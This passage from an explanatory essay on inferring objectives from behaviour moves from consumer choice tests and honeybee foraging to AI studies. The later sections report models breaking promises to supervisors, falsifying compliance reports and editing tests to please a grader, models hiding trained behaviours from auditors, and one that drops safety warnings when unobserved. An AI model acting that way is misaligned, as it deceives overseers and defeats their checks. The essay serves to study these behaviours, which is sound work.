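Here x is the basket, p is the prices, u is the basket's utility, and λ is roughly the utility of an extra dollar at the time. In the example, the other basket was $2 cheaper on both occasions, so the conditions are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

The theorem needs the assumption that more is better, or at least that for every basket, some slightly different basket is better. Otherwise a constant utility function would explain any purchases, just as a constant reward explains any behavior in inverse reinforcement learning. Dasgupta and colleagues exclude this trivial answer by requiring the chosen option to be the only best one in its set. Either way, the test requires a small assumption about the objective. "More is better" is natural for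 groceries, but it has no obvious counterpart for a coding assistant's answers, since a longer program isn't better for being longer.

Passing the test can also reveal very little. Suppose the person had bought 2 coffees and 6 rolls at the first prices, and 6 coffees and 2 rolls at the second. Each basket again costs $10, but the other would have cost $14, so the person never chose one basket when the other was affordable. The conditions are now u₂ ≤ u₁ + 4λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 4λ₂. With both λs set to 1, any two utilities within 4 of each other satisfy both conditions, so a rationalizing function can rank either basket higher.

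### How often would random choices pass?

Passing a consistency test is evidence of maximization only if random choices would probably fail it. *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) introduced a way to check this. The method simulates consumers who spend their whole budget but choose at random what to buy (R Documentation, *bronars {revpref}*). The test's power is the share of these consumers who violate the axiom.

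If a consumer picks a random point on the budget line in each of the two shopping trips, a violation occurs only when each basket is affordable at the other's prices. This happens with probability 1/3 for each basket, so 1/9 for both. A random shopper therefore passes with probability 8/9, which is only 0.17 bits on the scale used for tail positions.

Researchers often tolerate small violations, which they measure with Afriat's index of how much of a budget inconsistent choices waste. The shopper who bought the two contradictory baskets has an index of 0.8, or 20% waste, because the rejected basket cost $8 out of $10. This tolerance makes the test weaker. If the observer allows waste of up to 10%, about 7% of random shoppers fail instead of 11%.

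Passing a consistency test is much more informative when the test covers more choices. Suppose a system chooses once between every pair of n options. There are n! possible rankings and 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible patterns of choice, and each ranking fits exactly one pattern.

| Options | Choices | Chance that coin flips fit some ranking | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 12% | 3.1 |
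| 10 | 45 | 1 in 9.7 million | 23.2 |

The last column is the correction for searching many scores, applied to every ranking at once. With ten options, each of the 45 choices contributes 1 bit under the ranking that fits, and correcting for the search through 10! rankings subtracts log₂ 10! = 21.8 bits, leaving 23.2. The correction is exact here because no pattern of choices fits two rankings. An observer can therefore gather strong evidence against random choice without knowing what the options are ranked by.

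Harbaugh, Krause and Berry gave such a test to schoolchildren and undergraduates in *GARP for Kids* (2001). Each participant marked a favorite combination of potato chips and fruit juice on each of 11 lists, then received the choice from one list picked at random. The simulated participants in the bottom row chose at random, in proportion to how often the real ones picked each combination.

| Group | Average violations | No violations | Afriat's index |
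|---|---|---|---|
| About 7 years old | 4.3 | 26% | 0.93 |
| About 11 years old | 2.1 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates | 2.0 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Random choices | 8.3 | 2% | 0.75 |

A perfect record on these lists is worth about 5.6 bits, so even the youngest children were not choosing at random. Harbaugh and colleagues warn against concluding that only a quarter of seven-year-olds can choose rationally, because more people might fail a harder test. In an earlier experiment by Reinhard Sippel, with eight goods and ten budgets, 24 of 42 students violated GARP.

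The researchers first tried the test on economics faculty and graduate students, but had to drop them as a comparison group. These participants knew the theory and cared more about avoiding an embarrassing violation than about which snacks they got. Most picked the combinations at the ends of the lists because they knew this would guarantee a pass. An observer who inferred utility functions from their choices would have concluded that they strongly preferred juice or chips, when they were trying to be consistent.

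### What counts as the same option?

A guest takes an apple from a tray with several apples and several oranges. Later, when the tray holds one apple and several oranges, the guest takes an orange. If the options are "apple" and "orange", the guest has chosen each over the other, and no ranking fits. But the guest may think it rude to take the last apple. In that case, "one of several apples" and "the last apple" are different options, and both choices fit a ranking that puts one of several apples above an orange and an orange above the last apple.

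Dasgupta and colleagues adapt this example from Amartya Sen and add one of their own. A diner orders beef stew on cold days and rice salad on hot days. An observer who doesn't know the weather sees inconsistent choices from the same menu. The inconsistency disappears once the weather is part of each option, as in "stew in cold weather" and "stew in hot weather".

Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that nobody can refute maximization by watching choices in a setting they don't control. Inconsistent choices may mean that the person isn't maximizing, or only that the observer has divided up the options differently than the person does. The observer can't try every way of describing the options because there are endlessly many. Consistent choices don't verify maximization either, because a contradiction might appear under the description that matters to the person. They therefore agree with Boland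 that the claim is untestable, but argue that his reason is wrong.

This is logically correct, but redescriptions are not all equally available, because some use up more of the evidence than others. Suppose the diner chooses between every pair of ten dishes, once on a cold day and once on a hot one. If one ranking explains all 90 choices, the evidence against coin flips is 68.2 bits. If the diner needs separate rankings for cold and hot days, it is 46.4 bits, which is still overwhelming. But if the observer treats every dish on every occasion as a new option, no option appears twice, so some ranking fits whatever the diner does and the evidence is zero. An observer who settles on a description in advance can therefore test it together with maximization, and can measure how much evidence each added distinction uses up.

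The two examples also differ in how easily an experimenter could control for them. For the stew, the experimenter could offer the same menu repeatedly in the same weather. For the fruit, the experimenter could keep several apples on the tray and remove only the pears. Dasgupta and colleagues accept that an observer could refute maximization by controlling every conceivable feature of the setting and knowing that this control was complete, but they doubt that such an experiment is possible or even coherent. Tests of language models come closer to it than tests of shoppers, because a tester can ask each question in a fresh session, where the model has no record of earlier choices, and keep every other word of the prompt the same.

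Even this control can't hold the menu itself fixed, because the test works by changing which options are on offer. Someone could always say that "an apple when pears are available" differs from "an apple when they aren't". To get any result, the observer has to assume that an option stays the same when the other options change.

That assumption fails when other people react to the menu. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a game in which player X first has actions a, b and c. In the only stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, X plays a and gets 10. When action d replaces c, the only equilibrium has X playing b and getting 12. X never uses c or d, and a and b are available in both games, yet X switches from a to b. X switches because d would give X 16 against the opponent's old move, so the opponent can no longer safely make that move. X maximizes the same payoffs in both games, but an observer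 who ranked only X's actions would find a contradiction. The same could happen with an AI agent that negotiates or competes with others.

### A satisficer that passes

Suppose instead that the observer has described the options properly and the choices fit one ranking perfectly. The system may still be a satisficer.

A coding assistant might always check its drafts in the order A, B, C, D and submit the first that passes at least 90% of the tests, or the last one it checked if none does. Suppose the drafts pass 60%, 92%, 99% and 95% of the tests, respectively. The assistant submits B when all four are available, C when only B is missing, D when choosing between A and D, and A only when there is no other draft. Every choice it could make from these drafts fits the ranking B, C, D, A.

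Any such procedure always picks the highest-ranked available option under a suitable ranking. That ranking places acceptable options above unacceptable ones, with the acceptable ones ordered from first to last in the search order and the unacceptable ones from last to first. Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant study this kind of satisficing in *A Model of Choice from Lists* (2006), where the decision-maker encounters the options in a given order.

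An observer who measured the assistant's submission, B, by the recovered ranking would put it first of four drafts, which is the full 2 bits. On the score the assistant actually uses, three of the four drafts, counting B itself, do at least as well as B, so it gets 0.4 bits. The recovered ranking mixes the assistant's standards with its search order, and the search order puts B ahead of a better draft.

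Shuffling the drafts before each choice does not identify the assistant as a satisficer. A satisficer will sometimes choose B over C and sometimes C over B, which no strict ranking allows. An observer who forbids ties will therefore conclude only that the assistant is inconsistent, while one who permits ties can fit the choices to a ranking with two levels, acceptable and unacceptable, which makes the assistant look like a maximizer of a pass/fail score.

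This could have happened in the snack experiment, where every list began with the combination that had the most juice. A child who was happy with anything and always circled the first item would have been perfectly consistent and seemed to strongly prefer juice.

Some people have also long argued that satisficing is really maximizing, since someone who stops early may be saving effort. Boland notes that anyone who defends satisficing by saying that more information would cost too much has assumed that people minimize costs, which is another way of maximizing. That is a fair reply to this defense, but it doesn't show that a particular satisficer weighs the costs. A threshold that stays the same when the cost of searching changes would be evidence that it doesn't.

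### When the observer knows what each option is worth

Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin could test satisficing because they set the value of each option themselves. In *Search and Satisficing* (2011), every option was an amount of money written out as a sum in words, such as "six plus five minus two", so participants had to do the arithmetic to learn what it was worth. The lists had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each sum had either three or seven operations.

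People often missed the largest amount, and on the longest lists with the hardest sums they missed it more than half the time. Final choices alone could not explain why, so the researchers also recorded provisional choices. Participants could select an option and change it at any time during a round. The computer then picked a moment at random and paid whatever was selected at that moment, which gave participants a reason to switch as soon as they found a better option.

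These records allow two tests. If people examine options one at a time and remember the best, each change of selection should be to a larger amount. If they are satisficers, they should stop once an amount passes some threshold, and should choose an amount below it only after looking at everything. Most participants fitted both descriptions. Their thresholds and the order in which they searched changed systematically with the list and the difficulty of the sums.

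Both tests require knowing the options' values. If the options had been paintings, a change from one to another would count as an improvement by definition, and the observer would have no amount to compare with a threshold. Even with the values known, participants might have been maximizing something broader than money. A person who loses a little patience with each sum may do best by stopping at a threshold, so the same record could come from maximizing money minus effort. Because money was the named objective, the experiment was able to show that participants weren't simply maximizing it.

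### Do language models choose consistently?

In the best-known early test of a language model, Yiting Chen and colleagues gave one of OpenAI's GPT models 25 budgets to divide in each of four areas: risky investments, payments now or later, sharing with another person, and food. Their paper, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), reports that the model's choices were largely consistent with GARP in all four areas, and more consistent than those of people who took a parallel test. Changing the model's randomness setting, or the age and gender it was told to assume, made little difference, but the model became less consistent when the question described the budget differently. Whether two wordings offer "the same" budget is another case of the apple problem, though here most people would agree that they do.

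High consistency with budgets doesn't require a model to compare many options. Simple rules of thumb are enough:

| Rule | Utility function that explains it |
|---|---|
| Spend half the budget on each good | xy |
| Buy equal amounts of both | the smaller of x and y |
| Spend everything on the cheaper good | x + y |

A model that follows any of these rules passes perfectly. If the model learned the rule from worked examples in economics textbooks, the utility function predicts how it will divide the next budget but may not help predict what it does elsewhere.

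Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested a much wider range of options in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They gave language models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, ranging from personal gains to world events, and asked which outcome the model preferred. Because models often favor whichever answer comes first, the researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the replies. Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

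The researchers also fitted a utility function to the answers and tested whether it predicted choices when questions were open-ended instead of offering two labeled options. The largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Predicting answers to new questions is better evidence of an objective than the absence of cycles, though the utility function still failed to predict a substantial share of choices.

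The low rate of cycles rules out random answers and makes it very unlikely that the models use a different ranking for every question, but it doesn't identify what they rank by. A model that always picked the outcome whose description came first in the alphabet would produce no cycles. More plausibly, a model may rank outcomes by what it would pursue if it could, by what it expects people to approve of, or by what a character in its training data would say. If these criteria put the 500 outcomes in the same order, further comparisons among those outcomes can't show which criterion the model uses. Researchers identified the economists who chose their snacks for the sake of consistency only by interviewing them afterwards. When a model's explanations may be unreliable, the observer needs cases where the criteria disagree, or tests that change what the model believes is rewarded.

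## How can rival guesses about the objective be told apart?

Only decisions where two objectives favor different actions can separate them, so a tester has to find such decisions or create them.

A few decisions can be enough to tell two candidate objectives apart if the objectives disagree about them. Suppose a system takes the better of two actions, by its own objective, 90% of the time. Where objectives A and B disagree, its choice is nine times as probable under one as under the other. If A is the true objective, four such decisions typically shift the odds by about 1,100 to 1 in favor of A. Decisions on which A and B agree don't change the odds, no matter how many there are.

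### Why honeybees leave with a part-filled crop

A honeybee carries nectar back to the hive in a pouch called the crop. Bees often return with the crop only partly full, even when the flowers they leave behind still offer nectar. Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, compared two objectives that might explain this. For a trip that collects energy G, uses up energy C and takes time T, they are

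rate = (G − C) / T

efficiency = (G − C) / C

Both objectives can favor an early return, because a loaded bee uses more energy in flight. But the extra energy use matters much more for efficiency, and the difference depends on how long the bee flies between flowers. The table gives the best number of flowers to visit under each objective, for a bee whose crop holds the nectar of about 55 flowers. The middle row is the researchers' example, and the other two follow from their equations.

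| Seconds of flight between flowers | Best load for rate | Best load for efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55 | 55 |
| 20 | 55 | 19 |
| 50 | 47 | 8 |

When flowers are three seconds apart, a full crop is best under both objectives, so watching bees in a dense patch could not show which objective they follow. The researchers therefore built a patch where they controlled the time between flowers. They placed three artificial flowers 30 meters from the hive, refilled each one after every visit, and used a sliding cover to keep the bee in the air until they let it land. Each of the twelve bees had its own average gap between flowers, from about 4 to 50 seconds.

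The bees took far less nectar than rate maximization predicts (t = 8.54 in a paired test), but on average their loads did not differ significantly from what efficiency maximization predicts (t = 0.43). Efficiency still fit better when the researchers doubled or halved their estimates of the bees' energy use.

The reference distribution is every load from 1 to 55 flowers. At 20 seconds, a bee that leaves after 19 flowers ranks first on efficiency (5.8 bits) but 37th on rate (0.6 bits). It brings home about 19% less energy per second than it could, so an observer who knew only about rate would have called it careless.

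Schmid-Hempel and colleagues suggest a reason for bees to favor efficiency. A worker's ability to fly wears out with use, so the energy it spends in flight uses up part of a limited lifetime supply. A hive with a limited number of workers may therefore gain more if each one uses energy sparingly.

There are two reasons to be less sure of efficiency than of the failure of rate. A test of average differences can miss errors that cancel out, and the fitted line was

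observed load = 0.66 × predicted load + 8.3

This line gives about 15 flowers where efficiency predicts 10, and about 35 where it predicts 40, so the bees adjusted their loads less than maximizing efficiency requires. Later measurements also cast doubt on whether carrying nectar takes extra energy. *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee* reports that bees with the same weight in the crop used more energy when the food source was more rewarding, and concludes that the weight carried doesn't determine the energy used in foraging. If carrying a load takes no extra energy, the equations predict a full crop under both objectives, so part-filled crops are evidence against both. Bees may instead return early to exchange information with other workers, an explanation the 1985 paper mentions but doesn't model.

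### Moving the coin

The best-known example in machine learning comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must dodge obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles.

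Training rewarded only reaching the coin, but "reach the coin", "run to the right" and "reach the end wall" all led to the same moves in every training level. Moving the coin didn't separate the last two objectives, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right, which fits "run to the right". The critic, the part of the same system that estimates future reward, fits "reach the end wall" instead, because its estimates were highest just before the wall.

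A similar test used shape and color. An agent was trained to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

Cases that show an observer which objective an agent has learned can also change that objective if they are included in training. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent pursued the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the training coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

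Langosco and colleagues contrast the ambiguity in CoinRun with harmless ambiguity, such as a change in a reward's unit. The dangerous kind is between rewards that have agreed in every situation so far but would disagree in a new one.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In the coin example, the tester can change the environment. It is harder to tell a language model that does what its developers intend from one that does whatever its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers in training, will reward. A good grader rewards what the developers intend, so the two models behave alike. If a tester writes in the prompt that the grader rewards something else, a capable model may treat the claim as false or detect the test.

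Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, create the disagreement by changing what the model believes. The work comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers, and measure it in four steps:

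1. Choose a feature that a program can have or lack, such as Python's compact "list comprehensions" in place of ordinary loops.
2. Write thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, in which the grader prefers comprehensions and another authority prefers loops. Write a second set with the preferences swapped.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often they use comprehensions.

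Each copy reads about 9,200 documents. They describe what the authorities prefer but never show an AI model acting on those preferences, because the copy might imitate such an example. The other authorities are users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law on coding style, included as a control that should matter little.

#### Why two authorities?

In a simpler version of the test, the documents described only one authority's preference. This version failed on models that the researchers had trained to please a known authority, because their behavior shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The models' written reasoning showed why. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and used them.

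A simple calculation shows the problem and how the contrast solves it. Suppose that learning of the grader's preference moves the log-odds of using a feature by g, toward or away from it, and that learning of the users' preference moves them by u. If the documents describe only the grader, and a share t of the new belief carries over to the users, the two copies differ by

2(g + t·u)

With t = 1, a model that cares only about users looks exactly like one that cares only about the grader. When the documents give the two authorities opposite preferences, nothing is left to infer, and the difference is

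2(g − u)

The model's ordinary coding habits cancel out because both copies share them, so only the difference between g and u remains. A model that both authorities influence equally therefore scores zero, the same as a model that neither influences.

#### Validation on known targets

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. For instance, swapping the grader's and users' preferences changed the use of comprehensions by 81 percentage points in the model trained to please the grader.

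The user-pleasing model was a partial failure. On the other three sets of tasks, it appeared to side slightly with the grader against users, although training had moved its score toward users. The researchers point out that the original model already leaned toward the grader and that this version had learned its role least well. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result. Changes between versions of one model are safer evidence than any single score, especially since some documents may be more convincing than others, which could favor one authority throughout.

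#### Promises, with and without a reward for keeping them

The main model tested was OpenAI's o3, at four points in a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, its preference for the grader over each of the other authorities grew during training. Scores for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, which is evidence against the idea that later versions merely absorb documents better. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

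Another test used honesty instead of coding style. To get the access it needs, the model must promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that insists on honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership insists on finishing the task. The table shows how often each copy of the model broke its promise.

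| Point in training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each column the leadership wants the opposite of what the grader rewards, so the late model followed the grader over the leadership both when that meant lying and when it meant being honest. The 87% is close to this model's rate before it read any documents, so the documents in which the grader rewards finishing hardly changed its behavior, while those in which the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the lying. The early model broke fewer promises than before with either set, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. In a second test, where the model could falsify a compliance report, the difference between the two sets was again small for the early model and large for the late one.

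The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, swapping the grader's preference changed how often gpt-oss-120b used comprehensions by an average of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the change was 2 points in the original and 15 in the cheating version. None of the documents mentioned cheating on tests, so the training seems to have taught the models a broader habit of doing what the grader prefers.

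Højmark and colleagues report several limits to their method. They needed many attempts to find documents that worked, so a score near zero on a new model could mean either no reward-seeking or a poor set of documents. Models that could recall the planted facts when asked often failed to use them in complicated tasks. The tasks were mostly short, and the rise during training comes from a single run. A model that becomes aware of the planted beliefs could also hide its preferences. The method can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

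### Wrong goal, weak ability or wrong map?

A system that misses a target may be pursuing a different goal, or it may be trying to reach the target and failing. Langosco and colleagues distinguished these explanations in a small grid using the method from *Agents and Devices*, which compares a goal-based description of behavior with a mechanical one. They counted every square the agent could reach as a possible goal. Of two policies that missed the goal, only one was competently heading somewhere else. It went straight to where the goal had been during training, and the goal-based description fitted it far better (a negative log probability of 14.1, against 30 for the mechanical one, where lower is better). The other policy got stuck when its starting point changed, and the mechanical description fitted it slightly better (69, against 72 for the goal-based one).

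Everitt and colleagues account for ability by comparing a model's performance with what its separately measured skills would allow. For example, a model might have to build the tallest tower it can from two of three blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A random pair makes a tower of 15 cm on average, and the tallest pair averages 16.25 cm. If the model's accuracy at measuring single blocks would let it average 16.2 cm, and it actually averages 15.9 cm, it achieves 0.9 cm of a possible 1.2 cm improvement over random choice, so its score is 0.75. A model that measures badly but makes full use of its ability would score 1.

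The scores ranked the models tested in early 2025 in roughly the same order on four different tasks, which suggests that they capture a lasting trait. A model's score often didn't match its skill. Two GPT-4 models were nearly perfect at building a specified tower, yet did no better than the others when building was the last step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote in one run that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each only once. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved performance, but not to the level its skills allowed.

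A score below 1 shows that the model isn't putting its full ability into the goal in the prompt, but it doesn't show what the model is doing instead. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep answers short or finish quickly, and a model with such a background goal would also take fewer measurements. A researcher could test this by letting the model order ten measurements with one short command. The model should then measure more if it favors brevity, but there is no reason to expect that if it simply isn't pursuing the tower goal.

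Mistaken beliefs are another rival explanation. An agent that pursues the goal but has the goal's location wrong can make the same moves as an agent that has the location right but pursues something else. Arghal and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by looking inside GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI. They had it navigate fully visible grids of up to 15 by 15 squares.

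Some of their tests were purely behavioral. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When there was a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward it. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model moves toward keys because keys usually mean progress in games. An observer who saw only grids with doors could not have noticed that the model also goes after keys it doesn't need.

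For the internal tests, the researchers trained a small probe network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The researchers take this as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

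That figure needs a baseline, because shifting the goal or the agent by a square or two will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Over all moves, the real grid explained the model's behavior slightly better than the reconstructed map, with 87% of moves optimal on the grid and 82.5% on the map. The map did better than the grid when the researchers let it include several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions makes almost any move easier to explain. Altering the activity at a single layer, at the points where the probe read the map, also didn't change the model's moves. The probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it in that form.

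### Where do the candidates come from?

In all these tests, the researchers knew which objectives to compare, but an auditor who suspects a hidden objective has to guess what it might be before testing for it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues turned this problem into a game. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it without telling them what to look for. Three teams succeeded.

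In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the game into a repeatable benchmark with an AI agent as the auditor. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit it. The agent questioned a model, then submitted ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone, and in 58% with the best extra tool, which gives the model many varied fragments of text to continue.

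If the agent had been given a list of the 14 possible behaviors, ten random guesses would have included the right one 71% of the time, even if it never questioned the model. The agent often saw the evidence but still missed the answer. For example, it read in summaries that one model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but it reported flattery instead. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with coming up with the right one.

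An auditor who already has a guess about the objective can use a more sensitive test. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models that differed only in one hidden behavior. In one pair, one model stopped warning users of dangers when told that nobody would review its answers. Ten standard attacks failed to distinguish the two models in each pair. The researchers then trained both models on open examples of the suspected behavior, but let only 5% of their parameters change. In all five pairs, the model that already had the behavior picked it up faster. The difference largely disappeared when all the parameters could change, because any model can learn the behavior that way.

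An auditor can start with a rough guess and refine it, because the method also picked out seven *AuditBench* models when the training examples were only related to the hidden behavior. For a model that dismissed proposed AI laws, for instance, the examples argued for skipping safety checks and releasing powerful models quickly. Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

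### When the true objective is missing from the list

A tester can run these comparisons without knowing the right objective, but needs a list of candidates. If the true objective isn't on the list, the test will still select the candidate whose recommendations best match the true objective's in the situations tested.

CoinRun shows how this can mislead. An observer who had listed only "reach the coin" and "reach the end wall" would have moved the coin, watched the agent run past it, and concluded that the objective was to reach the end wall. That conclusion would have correctly predicted the agent's behavior on every ordinary level. It would have failed only at the permeable wall, which nobody would build without first thinking of a third possibility.

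Rejecting a guess about the objective is more reliable than declaring one the winner, because a rejection doesn't depend on which other guesses are on the list. The moved coin rules out "reach the coin" for a competent agent that can see the coin, whatever the agent's actual objective is. The part-filled crops count against rate maximization whether or not efficiency is the right alternative. A rejection does depend on assumptions about what the system can do and what it knows, so measurements of ability and belief matter.

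An observer can sometimes detect that the list of candidate objectives is incomplete. Suppose a system nearly always repeats its choice when it faces the same decision again, yet the best-fitting objective predicts only 70% of its choices. Random error can't account for the other 30%, so either the system makes consistent mistakes or the list lacks an objective that matters. The bees' habit of adjusting their loads too little is such a warning. A good fit is limited evidence that the list is complete, because it covers only the situations tested.

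In the belief tests, a missing authority can also distort the comparison itself. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that something outside their list, such as OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave, might influence a model more than the grader does. If the model treats the grader's preferences as a better guide to that specification than the leadership's, its score will favor the grader even though it doesn't care about the grader's approval. In the notation above, with s for the influence of the missing authority, and t_G and t_L for how far beliefs about the grader and the leadership carry over to it, the difference becomes

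2(g − l) + 2s(t_G − t_L)

where l is the leadership's own influence. A third set of documents that fixed the specification's preference would remove the second term, but only for an authority that someone had thought to include.

The granularity problem Rajcic and Søgaard raise also applies to lists of candidate objectives. "Run to the right" might mean running right in this game, running right in any game, or making the scenery scroll. A test that doesn't separate these supports all of them, so its result is best stated as a set of objectives that predict the same behavior in every test so far. How finely to divide the set depends on what the observer needs to predict. A developer who wants to know whether a model will lie when its grader rewards lying can test that directly, without first deciding whether the model values approval, reward or its own survival.
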